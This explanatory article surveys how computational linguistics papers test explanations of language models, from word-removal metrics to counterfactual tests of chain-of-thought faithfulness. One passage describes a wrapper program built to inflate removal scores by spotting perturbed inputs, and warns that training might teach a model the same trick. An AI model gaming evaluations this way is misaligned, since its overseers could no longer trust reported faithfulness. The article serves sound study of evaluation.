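# How recent computational linguistics papers test whether explanations of language models are useful

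## Kinds of explanation and the qualities they are judged on

A language model uses millions or billions of learned numbers to compute an output, such as a label, an answer or an essay, from a text. Nobody can tell the reason for an output by reading those numbers. Interpretability, or explainability, is the field that develops methods for providing such reasons. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, define an explanation as an insight into some mechanism of a language system, communicated to the people concerned in terms they can understand. Much of this work appears at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, chiefly ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, which are the main venues for natural language processing (NLP) research.

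Researchers have developed explanation methods faster than they have agreed on how to test them. An explanation may describe the model incorrectly, or describe it correctly without helping anyone. The kind of explanation and the quality being measured determine which of these faults a test can detect.

### Four explanations of one output

In an invented example, a language model sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It labels "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" as positive, with a probability of 0.65. Here are four explanations of that label.

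| Kind | Explanation of the label "positive" |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | superb +0.48, but +0.09, acting +0.05, plot −0.04, drags −0.30, other words near 0 |
| Free-text explanation | "The reviewer finds the story slow, but the praise for the acting outweighs the complaint." |
| Chain of thought | "The first clause criticises the plot. 'But' marks a turn. The second clause praises the acting strongly. So the review is positive." |
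| Concept-based explanation | Praise for performances: strong push towards positive. Complaints about pace: weak push towards negative. |

A feature attribution scores or highlights the input words that mattered for the output. The simplest method is to delete one word at a time and rerun the model. If deleting "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.65 to 0.17, "superb" scores 0.48. Other methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent a word. LIME, a widely used tool, fits a simple model to the language model's behaviour on inputs similar to the one being explained. SHAP, the main alternative, averages a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words. Sun (2026) points out in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that single-word scores miss words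 that act together. "But", for example, matters only through the clauses it joins. Some methods therefore score pairs of words or phrases.

A free-text explanation is a reason written in ordinary sentences. Often the model itself writes it, and it is then called a self-explanation. The model may write the reason before, after, or together with the label. A reason written after the label cannot have helped the model produce that label.

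A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Researchers introduced it to raise accuracy on multi-step problems and later began using it as an explanation. Calderon and Reichart class it with free-text explanations. It deserves a separate category in evaluation because the written reasoning is part of the model's input when it produces the answer, so an evaluator can edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

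Concept-based explanations start from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) divides such an explanation into three parts. The method first looks for directions in the space of activations that might correspond to concepts. It then estimates how much each direction matters to the output, for instance by multiplying how strongly the text activates the direction by the gradient of the output along it. Finally, it gives each direction a readable name, such as the five words that activate it most or a label proposed by another language model. An error can enter at any of these steps. For example, the name "praise for performances" may misdescribe a direction that affects the output, or it may accurately describe one that has no effect.

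*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports an experiment with 37,500 film reviews as training data. Its method examined snippets of ten consecutive words and found four concepts in a classifier. One consisted of very positive adjectives, such as "excellent" and "wonderful". Another consisted of comments on the plot that neither praised nor criticised the film directly, yet it was associated with positive sentiment. A list of highlighted words from one review would hardly have revealed this association.

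### Four qualities, and how they come apart

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible the explanation seems to people. Simulatability is how well the explanation lets a simulator, which can be a person or another language model, predict the explained model's outputs. Utility is how much the explanation helps a person reach a goal, such as making a correct decision.

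The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility owes most to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an ACL opinion paper by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). They took both terms from earlier writers, but found that many papers confused the two or did not specify which one they measured. They illustrate the harm with a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model's reasoning, the judge is arguably worse off than with no explanation.

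In the film review example, suppose that the word "acting" appeared mostly in favourable reviews during training, and that the classifier now responds only to that word. The free-text explanation in the table is then plausible but unfaithful. An attribution with all its weight on "acting" would be faithful, but most readers would take it for a bug. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation metrics, that people cannot tell whether an odd explanation comes from a flawed model or a flawed explanation method.

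The same classifier would label "The acting is dreadful" as positive. A reader could predict this from the odd attribution, but the free-text explanation would lead them to predict "negative". Here the more faithful explanation also has higher simulatability. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a person or a language model does the predicting. But a faithful explanation does not always make a model predictable. The scores in the table may be perfectly faithful for a classifier that weighs every word, yet leave a reader unable to predict its label for "The acting is superb, but the plot drags". Researchers use the term label leakage for the opposite problem, where an explanation lets a simulator predict the label but contains nothing about how the model works, such as one that begins "In this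 favourable review...".

Jacovi and Goldberg constructed a case of utility without faithfulness, in which a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. On the film review, it might highlight "plot" and "acting" after a correct label, and the comma and the full stop after a wrong one. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when they saw punctuation highlighted, and their decisions would improve, although none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning. Better decisions are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

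An explanation can also have the other three qualities but lack utility. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a set of laptop reviews that average 15 words. People judge the sentiment of such texts correctly and confidently on their own, so they don't rely on the model, and no explanation can improve their decision. The same is true for a reader of our film review who only wants to know whether the critic liked the film.

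Measurements with people show a similar split. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked participants to infer a classifier's labels for beer reviews and rate their own confidence. Without explanations, accuracy was 80.8% and average confidence was 4.52. All four concept-based methods raised accuracy, to between 83.3% and 98.3%, but lowered confidence, to between 4.13 and 4.45. On news articles, all four also raised accuracy, while two lowered confidence and two raised it slightly. Confidence is only a rough stand-in for plausibility. Participants also saw explanations of the same outputs they had to infer, which Poché, Jacovi and colleagues rule out because it can leak the label. Even so, the confidence ratings alone would have suggested that the explanations did harm on the beer reviews.

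### Three levels of evaluation

Tests also differ in how close they come to real use. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), published outside the ACL venues, set out three levels that NLP researchers still use.

"Functionally grounded" tests replace human judgement of an explanation's quality with a proxy that a computer can calculate. An evaluator might delete the word "superb" and check whether the model's label changes. These tests are inexpensive and repeatable, but Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend them mainly where experiments with people have already validated the proxy, or where a method is too immature to test with people.

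Simplified tasks with people ("human-grounded") keep the core of the real use but not its setting. Laypeople might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's label from an explanation and an input, or say what change to the review would make the label negative. Realistic tasks with people ("application-grounded") test explanations in the work they are supposed to help with, such as doctors making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a demanding benchmark for these realistic tasks, which is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task.

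Their rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. A paper claiming that explanations improve diagnoses needs to test them with doctors, while a claim of sparser attributions can be tested by counting words. Results at one level do not necessarily hold at another. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which explanations affected people's predictions of a model's behavior differently from the decisions they made with its help. *ConSim* replaces the human simulator with a language model, which makes the test far cheaper but, strictly speaking, moves it down to the level without people.

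Most papers on explainable AI don't test their explanations with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) searched a database for work on explainable AI in general, not only on language. Of 18,254 papers, 128 (0.7%) had tested explanations with people. The true share is probably higher, because the search found only papers whose title or abstract paired a word like "human" or "user" with one like "evaluation" or "experiment". It would miss a study that mentioned only "participants". An earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, covering 300 papers from leading AI conferences, put the share at one in five. Many of the 128 papers also tested explanations poorly, doing little more than asking people whether a method seemed explainable.

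### Why there is no answer key

An evaluator can score the film-review classifier by comparing its labels with the labels that people gave. Evaluators can rarely score explanations this way, because an answer key for faithfulness would have to record what happened inside the model, which is what the explanation was meant to reveal. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people can neither judge faithfulness nor write the correct answers for it, because if they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation.

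Several datasets include human annotators' marks on the words that justify a label. Annotators would surely mark "superb" in our review, even if the classifier had responded only to "acting", so agreement with them measures plausibility. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that free-text explanations lack even this kind of reference answer. A dozen differently worded reasons for the label could all be acceptable.

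One partial solution is to build the data so that the right explanation is known in advance. For example, an evaluator could generate reviews in which a single invented word decides the label, train a classifier on them, and check whether the attribution picks out that word. *Unifying VXAI* counts such comparisons as tests of fidelity, a near-synonym of faithfulness. However, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the correct label from the features that the model actually used. A model can predict the right labels from features the designer did not intend, and an attribution that correctly identified those features would be scored as wrong. Artificial data can therefore test faithfulness only if the evaluator also establishes that the model follows the intended rule.

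All other tests use indirect measures. Researchers alter the input and observe the output, have a simulator guess the model's answers, or count correct decisions. Each measure relies on an assumption, for example that a word matters if and only if deleting it changes the label. Jacovi and Goldberg also propose that such tests assess how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs, instead of simply judging it "faithful" or "unfaithful". Because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. A method might still be good enough for film reviews but too unreliable for answering questions.

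### Who needs the explanation, and for what

The importance of each of the four qualities depends on who reads the explanation. Calderon and Reichart group readers' needs into four kinds: building better models, running a business (which includes complying with the law), doing science, and protecting society. Developers may want to see inside the model so they can repair it. A physician needs a local explanation, which covers the prediction for one patient, while a scientist looking for general patterns needs a global one, which covers the model's behaviour across all the data. Clients and customers want to know about the decision that affects them. A regulator may need only evidence that the model performs equally well for two groups of people, without an account of single decisions.

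To see whether practice reflects these differences, Calderon and Reichart had a language model classify 2,009 papers by their titles and abstracts. In a manual check of 100 papers, over 90% of the classifications were correct. Papers that explain how internal components work were five times as common within NLP as outside it. Local explanations were used in 66.5% of healthcare papers, compared with 25% of neuroscience papers. Explanations in terms of concepts, which should suit non-experts faced with long texts, made up only 2%. These figures describe what researchers in each field used and are weaker evidence of what patients or customers need. Calderon and Reichart attribute part of the pattern to convenience, since LIME and SHAP come as well-documented software.

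Two people with the same interest may still need different explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention two factors, time and expertise. Someone at a hospital bedside has little time, while a scientist can study a model for days. Specialists may prefer a larger, more sophisticated model that confirms facts they know.

The evaluator's first step is therefore to write down who will use the explanation and for what, which is often left out. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) criticizes many methods for displaying information about a model without specifying who should use it and how. The checklist for researchers in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) starts with a specific problem to solve, then an audience. Both papers accept that some research aims only at understanding, in which case that is the purpose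 to state. For the film-review classifier, the statement might read, "A developer will use attributions to find words that the model should not be relying on." This purpose makes faithfulness more important than plausibility, because the developer is looking for attributions that seem odd. It also means that the test must include reviews that the classifier gets wrong.

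## Testing highlighted words by removing them

Before using attributions to find words that the film-review classifier should not rely on, a developer must know that the highlighted words led the model to its label. The usual check is to delete those words and run the model again. If the model relied on them, the probability of its original label should fall.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

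The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the full text and record its label and the probability of that label.
2. Rank the words by their attribution scores.
3. Delete the highest-ranked words, for example the top 10%, and record the new probability of the same label.
4. Return to the full text, keep only the highest-ranked words, and record the probability again.

DeYoung and colleagues named the two resulting scores in their ERASER benchmark (2020). Let f(x) be the probability of the original label on the full text x, and let e be the highlighted words. Then:

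comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(e alone)

A high comprehensiveness score means that the highlighted words are necessary for the model's prediction, and a low sufficiency score means that those words alone are nearly enough to produce it.

Suppose the classifier labels the review "The acting is superb" positive with a probability of 0.90, and an attribution ranks "superb" as the most important word. The probability is 0.35 without "superb" and 0.85 with "superb" alone. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both results are good, because comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency should be low.

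Papers differ on whether a higher or lower score for sufficiency, the second measure, is better. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the score's sign so that higher is better. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) ignores the probability and counts how often the label stays the same, which also makes higher better. A sufficiency of 0.2 is therefore hard to interpret without the paper's definition.

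An attribution can score well when only the highlighted words are kept but poorly when they are deleted, because long texts are repetitive. On a set of film reviews, Hsia and colleagues highlighted the top 10% of words according to LIME. Keeping only those words changed the model's predicted probability by just 0.01. Deleting them lowered it by only 0.38 on average, presumably because the rest of the review still contained enough praise or complaint.

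### Averaging over the whole ranking

A cut-off at 10% is arbitrary. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) avoids choosing one by deleting the words one after another and averaging the drop in probability over all the steps. For a text of N words:

AOPC = (1/N) × the sum, for i = 1 to N, of [f(x) − f(x without the first i words in the ranking)]

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) defines comprehensiveness as the AOPC when deletion starts with the highest-ranked word, and sufficiency as the AOPC when it starts with the lowest-ranked. In the example, suppose the ranking is "superb", "acting", "is", "the", and the classifier gives 0.50 when no words are left.

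| Words deleted | Probability, highest-ranked deleted first | Probability, lowest-ranked deleted first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average drop | 0.48 | 0.12 |

The name comes from plotting such a column as a curve. The average drop corresponds to the area between the curve and the starting level of 0.90.

### Rescaling scores from different models

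Researchers often compare AOPC scores between models, for instance to show that a new training method makes a model easier to explain. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that did this, and argue that the comparison is invalid because different models can attain different scores.

Perfectly faithful explanations can get different scores for comprehensiveness, the average drop in a model's output as features are removed from most to least important. For example, two toy models each output a weighted sum of four yes-or-no features. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second, so both output 1.0 when all four features are present. An explanation that reports these weights is perfectly faithful, but it scores 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, where removing the most important feature alone lowers the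 output by 0.7. Interactions between words also affect the score. Deleting one of two words changes nothing if the model needs only one of them, but changes the output if it needs both. In two toy models of these cases, the best possible comprehensiveness was 0.60 when either word was enough and 0.925 when both were needed.

Real classifiers differ just as much. For Yelp reviews of at most 12 words, Edin and colleagues deleted the words in every possible order and recorded the highest and lowest AOPC. The upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 is close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second.

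Normalized AOPC places each score within its own range:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

Normalising scores can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A scores 0.30 on a possible range of 0.05 to 0.35, and model B scores 0.45 on a possible range of 0.10 to 0.80. Model B looks better on the raw scores, but after normalisation model A scores (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.30 = 0.83 and model B scores (0.45 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.50.

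Finding the limits takes a lot of computation, since a text of N words has N! possible removal orders (about 479 million for 12 words). For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up the order word by word and keeps only the most promising partial orders. Keeping five was enough for most datasets, but news articles from the AG News dataset required 1,000. With five, a text of 100 words took about a minute on one A100 processor.

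The correction matters mainly for comparisons between models. On AG News, model rankings by comprehensiveness before and after normalisation correlated at only 0.25, where 1 would mean an unchanged order. Rankings of attribution methods within a model correlated at 0.90. Someone choosing between LIME and attention for a single classifier can probably skip the extra computation, although Edin and colleagues caution that they tested too few models to be sure.

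Normalisation also leaves large differences between models. With the attribution method DecompX on longer Yelp reviews, a BERT classifier scored 0.75 and a RoBERTa classifier scored 0.44, though both were trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that RoBERTa fits the assumptions of the attribution methods poorly, such as the assumption that words contribute independently.

### Leftover text that nobody would write

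Deleting "superb" from "The acting is superb" leaves a fragment unlike any review in the training data. The probability may fall because the model lost an important word or because it responds erratically to fragments. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. The problem is worse for sufficiency tests, where the model receives only a few scattered words from the text.

One fix is to retrain the model on texts with the highlighted words removed, so that texts with gaps resemble its training data. Hsia and colleagues object that this produces a different model from the one being explained. Other researchers add randomly masked texts to the original training data, but this also changes the model being tested, and only evaluators who control the training can do it.

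A gentler approach is to remove words at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. The model represents each word as a vector of numbers. In the soft version of the sufficiency test, as Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, describe it, a word with a score of 0.8 keeps its vector with a probability of 80%, and otherwise the evaluator sets the vector to zero. The comprehensiveness test uses the opposite probabilities, so the same word survives only 20% of the time. The evaluator then measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the one for the full text, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions. If D₀ is the distance when every vector is zero, the two scores are:

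Soft-NS (sufficiency) = max(0, D₀ − D when important words tend to stay) / D₀

Soft-NC (comprehensiveness) = D when important words tend to go / D₀

Higher scores are better on both measures. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built soft scores of this kind into a software toolkit instead of using complete deletion, which they consider inaccurate. In their trial on film reviews, DeepLIFT was the most faithful method overall, while SHAP agreed best with the words people had marked. Soft scores do not fully solve the problem because, as Huang and Chan acknowledge, a text with some of its vectors set to zero is still not a natural input.

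### Equal numbers of retained words

With soft removal, a method can do well on the sufficiency test just by giving every word a high score, because the model then still receives most of the text. In Huang and Chan's test of a Llama model on IMDB reviews, the average number of words kept ranged from 8 for the Value Zeroing method to 80 for random scores. The random scores reached a Soft-NS of 0.132, higher than all six established attribution methods in the comparison, which scored between 0.032 and 0.089.

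Huang and Chan's corrected metrics, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, fix the expected share of retained words at a chosen value π. The evaluator raises every score to the same power α, chosen so that the average score equals π. Suppose a method gives the four words of "The acting is superb" scores of 0.01, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.81. The average is 0.29, so the expected number of retained words is about 1.2. To reach π = 0.45, the evaluator sets α to 0.5, which takes square roots and turns the scores into 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. The words keep the same ranking, and the expected number retained is now 1.8 for this method and any other. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

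With this control, random scores had the lowest average π-Soft-NS on both models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, as they should. On π-Soft-NC, however, random scores beat several attribution methods on average, and with one of the models they beat every method on SST-2, a dataset of short film-review sentences. The attribution methods generally beat random scores only when π was above 0.5, meaning that more than half of the text was involved, which is far more than readers usually see highlighted.

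Huang and Chan also introduce an attribution method, Grad-ELLM, which has the best average π-Soft-NC on both models. On one model, it leads only because of the BoolQ dataset, where scores reach 2.4 because Soft-NC can exceed 1. Over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM would average 0.55, slightly below attention and Value Zeroing at 0.57.

### What fills the gap

An evaluator can replace words with other text instead of deleting them. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested how much this choice matters. Their framework first measures how much of the model's confidence the highlighted words preserve. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.72 with only the highlighted words, "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 with no text. The two words therefore preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the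 confidence that the full text adds.

They then repeat the measurement with 50 random selections of the same number of words. If the highlighted words beat 46 of them, the win rate is 92%. Random highlights would achieve a win rate of 50%. Because the random selections produce equally unnatural text, the comparison should partly correct for the damage that deletion does to any input. A result on one sentence is still weak evidence, since 46 wins out of 50 give a p-value of about 0.10 by the paper's formula, but the main experiments average over 500 texts per dataset.

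The second way to remove words, retrieval infill, replaces them with passages from other texts in the dataset after filtering out words that indicate the label. In the example, the win rate falls from 92% to 44%, even though the model and the highlighted words are the same.

Basu and Chakraborty evaluated seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The largest gap between deletion and infill results was on e-SNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. There, attention highlights for Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill. On long IMDB reviews, the same model's win rate was higher with infill (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%). For Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI, the win rates were nearly equal, at 77.3% with deletion and 77.5% with infill.

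When the two figures disagree, neither is the correct one. Infill keeps the text looking natural, but the borrowed passages may carry sentiment that pulls the prediction in another direction. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both figures and trusting the result when they agree. This is sensible, but they checked the rule on only a handful of cases with a clear outcome. In four of these, for example, the attribution had picked words like "a" and both win rates were zero.

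The random comparison also shows when highlights are worse than chance, which a raw comprehensiveness score cannot do. In 18 of 56 combinations of English dataset, model and attribution method, the win rate under deletion was below 50%, and Basu and Chakraborty call these "anti-faithful". The term is too strong for most of them, because only two had win rates below 40%. A clearer case is GPT-2 on French reviews, where attention highlights had a win rate of 15.8%.

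### High scores without better highlights

Hsia and colleagues showed that someone could get good scores without improving the explanations. They wrapped a classifier in a second program that detects whether an incoming text is a complete review, only the highlighted words, or a review with those words removed. Detecting this is easy because the three look very different. The program sends complete reviews to the original classifier, so the labels and highlights stay the same. It outputs a probability of 1 for the label when given only the highlighted words, and 0 when given a review without them.

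For "The acting is superb", the program would raise comprehensiveness from 0.55 to 0.90 and improve sufficiency from 0.05 to −0.10, the best values possible for a starting probability of 0.90. In the experiment on film reviews, the program raised comprehensiveness for attention highlights from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the classifier's accuracy on complete reviews. For randomly chosen highlights, it raised comprehensiveness from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without the program.

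The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. An evaluator who compares attribution methods on an ordinary classifier doesn't need to worry about such a program. The result is more troubling for research that trains models to be explainable and offers better removal scores as proof, because training could unintentionally teach a model to treat fragments differently from complete texts.

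The same paper shows that EVAL-X, a test meant to catch label leakage in highlights, can miss it. EVAL-X uses a separate model, trained on randomly masked texts, to predict the label from the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues highlighted the ten words in each review that were most typical of the classifier's label in the training data. These highlights contain no information about how the classifier works. EVAL-X still reached 83.7% accuracy with them, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews. The drop was below the 10% threshold that Hsia and colleagues set for a warning.

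### Comparing words, pairs and phrases

Removal scores also favour explanations that highlight more text, which makes it hard to compare methods that score single words with methods that score combinations of words. For example, a fact-checking model might read the claim "The actor was born in California" and the evidence "She is a native of Los Angeles". Its top explanation might be the word "California", the pair "California" and "Los Angeles", or the pair of phrases "born in California" and "a native of Los Angeles". Deleting the phrases will affect the prediction most because it removes the most text.

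The diagnostic framework that Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein presented at NAACL in 2025 deletes the same number of distinct words for each type of explanation. It evaluates four properties. Faithfulness is measured by comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Agreement with human annotations compares the highlights with words or phrases that people marked. Simulatability is how much better a second model predicts the first model's labels when given the highlights. Complexity is how evenly the scores are spread over the words, on the assumption that a few high scores are easier to understand than many similar ones.

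Sun and colleagues applied the framework to SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. They used two small models, BERT and BART, and three attribution techniques, which makes 12 comparisons. Phrase pairs had the best sufficiency in 7 of the 12 and the best simulatability in 9, where they improved the second model's predictions by up to 7.9 points. They also matched human annotations more closely than single words did. But they never had the best comprehensiveness, which was highest for single words in 7 comparisons and for word pairs in the other 5.

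According to Sun and colleagues, phrases include extra words that make them coherent but contribute nothing to the prediction, which lowers their comprehensiveness scores. They attribute the phrases' good sufficiency scores to the same coherence. Phrases may also score well on sufficiency because they are closer to natural text than a few scattered words are, in which case the test's use of unnatural inputs would favor them. The framework cannot separate these two explanations. On FEVER, both kinds of pairs did little or no better than randomly selected words on sufficiency.

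### Highlights with a known right answer

Evaluators can run a more direct test when they know which words the model must have used. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues create such cases in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025, published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026). For example, they ask a model where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, and it answers "Newport" from memory. They then give it a text that places the headquarters in Ankara. If the model now answers "Ankara", it must have taken the answer from the text, and a good attribution should highlight that word.

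In many artificial datasets, a model may reach the intended answer by an unintended route. This design avoids that problem because the model's answer shows which source it used. The framework covers four situations: one text that contradicts the model's memory, one irrelevant text, two texts that contradict the model's memory with different answers, and one contradicting text paired with an irrelevant one. The evaluator checks whether the highlights show that the model used a text, which text it used when there were two, and which word supplied the answer.

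The tests covered four attribution methods on five models with up to 7 billion parameters. Feature ablation blanks out one word at a time. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The third method uses attention weights from the model's last layer. The fourth, MechLight, is new. It searches all the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, for the one that does most to favour the chosen answer over its rival. It then highlights the words that head attends to.

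MechLight did best overall, but none of the methods did well. When a text contradicted the model's memory, feature ablation's scores for the top five words removed about 20% of the uncertainty about whether the model had used the text. MechLight's scores removed about 17%, and those from integrated gradients and attention removed about 9%. With two texts, MechLight removed 25% of the uncertainty about which one the model had used. All the methods became less accurate as texts grew longer. In long inputs, feature ablation and integrated gradients favoured the second text regardless of which one the model had used, and MechLight and attention favoured the first.

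The weak results for integrated gradients and attention surprised Sun and colleagues, because both methods had scored well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency with the same models. A method can apparently pass removal tests and still fail to show a user where an answer came from. Integrated gradients ranked the answer word in the text almost as highly as MechLight did, but it ranked the text's words about as highly when the model had answered from memory. A user who saw "Ankara" highlighted would therefore learn little about whether the model had relied on the text.

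MechLight leads, but it can find the right attention head only if both competing answers are known in advance, which is easy in this test and unusual elsewhere. The framework applies only to short answers that appear word for word in the text and contradict the answer the model learned in training. When the two agree, it is impossible to tell from the answer which source the model used.

### What removal tests leave out

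AOPC measures how well an attribution ranks all the words in a text, including low-ranked words that readers are unlikely to look at. Sun and colleagues examined only the top five words in their main context-use tests because people tend to consider a few causes of an event rather than all of them. An attribution could have a high AOPC but a poor top five, or the reverse.

Even a perfect ranking of words does not show how the model combined them, for example whether it needed both "superb" and "brilliant" or only one. A free-text explanation could describe this, but it does not rank words to delete, so evaluators have to adapt removal tests before applying them to self-explanations.

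The scores also don't measure whether the highlights will make sense to people. Basu and Chakraborty compared win rates with human annotations for three models on e-SNLI and found almost no correlation (below 0.04 in either direction), so highlights that passed the removal test were about as likely as others to match the words that people considered important.

Removal tests involve no readers, so they do not measure whether highlighting "superb" helps a person notice more of the classifier's errors, work faster, or make a better decision. Sun and colleagues defend automatic tests as a way to discard unfaithful methods before paying participants, and suggest that later studies with people check whether the measured properties correspond to any practical benefit.

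## Testing whether a written explanation reflects the model's reasoning

A film-review classifier might explain the label "positive" with the sentence "the praise for the acting outweighs the complaint". This claim depends on the word "outweighs", which isn't in the review, so evaluators can't test it by deleting that word. Instead, they change the input in other ways, or change the explanation or the model, and check whether the answer and the explanation are still consistent.

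The tests examine two properties, which Siegel and colleagues distinguish in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024). An explanation is causally faithful if the model's answer depends on it. It is explanatorily faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached the answer, even if it was written afterwards. A chain of thought can be causally faithful without being explanatorily faithful. For example, a note that the director is famous might lead the model to write favourable reasoning about a film without mentioning the note, and that reasoning might then lead the model to produce the label "positive".

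### Inserting a word into the input

Atanasova and colleagues introduced the counterfactual test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, a 2023 ACL paper. The evaluator records the model's answer, inserts one word into the input, and runs the model again. If the answer changes, the inserted word influenced it, so the new explanation should mention that word. If the explanation omits the word, the test counts it as unfaithful.

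*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from e-SNLI, in which a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In the text, a teacher is warning her students to be quiet in a museum. The statement is that she is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. Qwen2.5-72B answered "neutral" with near certainty. When the evaluators changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", it answered "contradiction" with a probability of 97%. The model passed the test because its explanation mentioned exultant enjoyment.

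In the other example, the text describes a man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the statement is that the man is outdoors. The model predicted "neutral" with 99.8% confidence. When "building" was changed to "greyish building", it predicted with 94% confidence that the text supported the statement. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it didn't mention "greyish". Few people would have guessed that this word mattered, so an evaluator has to run the model to find influential words.

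The score is the share of answer-changing insertions that the explanation mentions. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole input as its explanation, which always includes the inserted word. The 2024 paper prevents this with the correlational counterfactual test (CCT). For every insertion, including those that leave the answer unchanged, the evaluator records whether the explanation mentions the word and how much the model's probabilities changed. The CCT score is the correlation between the two. A model that mentions every word gets no credit, because its mentions don't show which words mattered.

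Using probabilities also removes an oddity of the original test, which counts a word that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% but not one that raises it from 1% to 49%.

### How explanation length affects the score

The correlation has its own weakness in that it favours short explanations, because most inserted words have very little effect. On ComVE, a dataset in which the model picks the sentence that violates common sense, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. When influential words are this rare, mentioning unimportant words lowers the correlation more than leaving out important ones does.

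In a hypothetical example, a model can write short or long explanations. An evaluator makes 1,000 insertions, and 20 of them change the answer.

| | Short explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Influential words mentioned | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Other words mentioned | 49 of 980 (5%) | 294 of 980 (30%) |
| Original test | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Correlation | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Correlation if 500 insertions had changed the answer | 0.42 | 0.50 |

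The last row has the same percentages as the first two rows and differs only in the number of influential insertions, yet the long explanations now rank higher. This number depends mainly on which words the evaluator chose to insert, so it should not determine which explanations look more faithful.

The correlations in the table come from a simplified version of the test, the phi-CCT, which records only whether the answer changed. If t is the share of influential words mentioned, u the share of other words mentioned, and k the number of influential insertions divided by the number of other insertions, then:

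phi-CCT = √k × (t − u) / √[(k × t + u) × (k × (1 − t) + 1 − u)]

Siegel and colleagues recommend replacing the CCT with this version because it doesn't require probabilities, which companies often don't disclose for their models. Across their experiments, it accounted for 92% of the variance in CCT scores, compared with 9% for the original test.

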